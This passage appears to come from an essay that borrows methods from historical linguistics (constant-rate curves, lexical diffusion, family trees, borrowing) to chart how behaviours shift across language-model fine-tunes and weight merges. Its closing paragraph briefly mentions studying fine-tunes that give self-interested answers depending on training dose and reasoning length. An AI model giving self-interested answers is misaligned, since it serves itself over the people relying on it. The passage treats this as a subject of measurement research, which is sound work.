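where *t* is time, *s* is the rate of change and *k* sets how far the change has gone at time zero. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. According to Kroch, when one grammatical option replaces another, *k* may differ between contexts but *s* is the same in all of them. The linguist C.-J. Bailey had assumed the opposite, that a change moves faster in the contexts that favour it.

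One of Kroch's examples is British English, where *have got* has been replacing *have*. *Have got* is more common for temporary possession ("I've got a new job") than for permanent possession ("I've got brown eyes").

| Period | Temporary | Permanent | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1849 | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 3.3 |
| 1850–1899 | 34% | 16% | 18 points | 2.7 |
| 1900–1935 | 89% | 70% | 19 points | 3.5 |

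The gap between the two contexts grows in percentage points, but their odds ratio stays near 3, as a constant rate requires. For language models, the contexts could be different wordings of one question. If a single internal change caused the shift in all of them, their log-odds might rise in parallel even though their crossing points differed.

The best-known test case is the rise of *do* in sentences such as "Where do you live?" Kroch used data up to 1575 and found that *do* spread at similar rates in questions and negative statements, with slopes between 3.45 and 4.01. Ogura and Wang fitted the whole series, which runs into the eighteenth century, and got a very different result.

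| Sentence type | First known example | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | about 1175 | 3.41 |
| Negative statements | about 1280 | 5.90 |
| Negative questions | about 1370 | 6.90 |
| Affirmative questions | about 1380 | 7.73 |
| Negative commands | about 1422 | 13.44 |

Some researchers concluded that the later a context starts to change, the faster it changes. Kauhanen (2023), in *Grammar competition, speaker models and rates of change*, compared models with shared and separate rates, using a score that rewards a good fit and subtracts 2 points for each parameter. Up to 1575, giving each of five contexts its own rate adds four parameters, for a penalty of 8 points, but improves the fit by only about half a point. Over the full period, separate rates score much better. Something changed around 1575, either in the grammar or in the kinds of text that survive, and a single curve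 fitted across that date mixes two regimes. Fitting one curve across SFT and DPO is the same mistake, but it is easier to avoid because the training log records when the switch happened.

Equal rates don't prove a common cause, since unrelated changes can happen to run at the same speed. Unequal rates don't rule one out either. Kauhanen found that the English change from object–verb to verb–object order fitted a model with one underlying probability *P* and a fixed bias *b* for each context:

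*p* = *P* + *bP*(1 − *P*).

When *P* is one half, the new order appears 70% of the time in a context with a bias of 0.8 and 30% of the time in one with a bias of −0.8. A single change in *P* shifts both rates, but their log-odds don't rise in parallel. Kauhanen leaves open why rates should ever be constant, so the claim is more useful for suggesting which behaviours to investigate together than for proving that they belong together.

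### Changes that spread word by word

In the 1870s, the Neogrammarians, a group of German linguists, argued that a sound change affects every word containing the sound at once. Dialectologists replied that each word has its own history. Their view survives as lexical diffusion, the idea that a change spreads through the vocabulary word by word. If we apply these views to test items instead of words, the items' crossing points should form a bundle under the Neogrammarian view and be scattered under lexical diffusion.

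Lexical diffusion also suggests looking at the order of changes in the scatter, because the order in which words change is a clue to the cause. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Lexical frequency and diffusion*, argues that common words are the first to undergo changes that make them easier to pronounce. The middle vowel is lost in *every*, weakened in *memory*, and more likely to be kept in the rare word *mammary*. Changes by analogy tend to start with rare words, whose irregular forms people remember less well.

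Frequent words can also lead a change at first and lag later. Ogura and Wang counted how often English verbs took the new ending *-s* instead of *-th*.

| Verbs | 1500–1570 | 1570–1640 | 1640–1710 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 most frequent | 2.6% | 26.2% | 73.5% |
| 176 less frequent | 1.5% | 37.1% | 92.4% |
| 262 rarest | 0% | 25.8% | 96.0% |

Linear interpolation between the midpoints of these periods puts all three crossing points between about 1620 and 1640. A map of crossing points would show the groups as a tight bundle, and readers would need the transition widths to see that the common verbs started first and finished last.

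Testers could try the same analysis on a model with public training data by counting how often the material behind each item occurs. If common facts change first, repetition is probably driving the change. If a fine-tune overwrites rarely seen facts first, a new general pattern may be replacing facts the model had learned only weakly. Kapatsinski adds that overall frequency can mislead, because the change often depends on how frequently a word occurs in contexts that favour it. For a fine-tune, the equivalent would be how often an item's subject appears in examples of the new behaviour.

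### Family trees and borrowing

Historical linguists also arrange languages in family trees, which assume that a language splits into branches that then develop separately. This assumption suits dialects badly, because speakers of neighbouring dialects keep talking to each other after the dialects diverge. Kalyan, Francois and Hammarstrom (2019), in *Understanding language genealogy*, devoted a journal issue to alternatives. The assumption suits fine-tunes very well, because two fine-tunes of one base model have a documented common ancestor and, unless someone intervenes, no further contact.

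Linguists group languages on a family tree by the innovations they share, because any branch may keep an old feature. Suppose fine-tunes F1 and F2 both come from base model B, and F3 comes from F1. If all four models overuse the same phrase, the fine-tunes probably inherited it from B, so it isn't evidence of which fine-tunes are closest. If only F1 and F3 refuse medical questions, one change between B and F1 explains both. If only F2 and F3 refuse them, the explanation must be two separate changes or contact between branches.

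Languages in contact borrow from each other, as when English took *beef* from French. The nearest equivalent for AI models is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. This can carry a behaviour from one model family to another, so a tree built from behaviour alone would make the two models look more closely related than they are. Merging combines the weights of two models, so the result has two parents. The larger Olmo 3 has a merger in its history, so even its official lineage is a network rather than a tree.

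### Mixing the weights of two models

Merging also makes it possible to build the villages between two known points. If *W*_A and *W*_B are the weights of two related models, then for any α between 0 and 1,

*W*(α) = (1 − α)*W*_A + α*W*_B

is a working set of weights that nobody trained. With α = 0.25, the mixture is three quarters A and one quarter B. LoRA fine-tunes need some care, because the average has to be taken over the products *BA*. Averaging the *B*s and the *A*s separately and then multiplying them would pair each model's *B* with the other's *A*.

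If the two models are close enough, the gap between the raw scores of two competing answers changes roughly linearly with α. Under that assumption, three invented items would behave like this.

| α | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 3% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 11% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 30% | 97% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 99% |

Every item changes smoothly along the path between two models, but the items cross one half at different points, at about 0.50, 0.92 and 0.08. The path can therefore be a continuum even if most items differ between its ends.

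The assumption fails badly for unrelated models. For example, a tiny network can have two internal units, each of which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. One unit receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network subtracts the second result from the first, which gives back *x*. Listing the units in the opposite order doesn't change the network's output. But averaging the weights of the two versions, with a share α for the second, gives a network that returns (1 − 2α)²*x*, so the halfway model returns zero for every input although both originals return *x*. A common ancestor helps because it usually keeps corresponding units in the same positions.

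Experiments with image classifiers fit this picture. Mixtures of networks that shared the early part of their training usually perform about as well as the original networks, while mixtures of networks trained from different random weights usually do much worse. The Olmo 3 merger shows that a midpoint between language models can also be useful. These results concern overall performance, so a tester would have to measure a specific behavior, such as refusals, at many values of α to find out whether it changes smoothly.

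Even if the path were smooth, we could not tell from it when the change happened in training, because training rarely moves the weights in a straight line. Mixing also cannot replace a dose series, because an equal mixture of Kaplan's 0% and 100% fine-tunes may not behave like the model Kaplan trained at a 50% dose.

### What remains of the dialect model

Even with these corrections, dialectology's methods apply to model versions better than its explanations do. Testers can still plot each behaviour separately, check whether the behaviours change at the same points, and treat a continuum as a possible result. But they have to look outside dialectology to explain what they find, starting with the training data and the objective.

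A map becomes useful again when researchers vary two things at once, as Kaplan did with dose and, for some fine-tunes, length of reasoning. With dose on one axis and length of reasoning on the other, the fine-tunes would cover an area, and the isogloss for self-interested answers would be a line across it. The line's slope would show how much extra reasoning offsets a higher dose, which a single series of checkpoints could not show.
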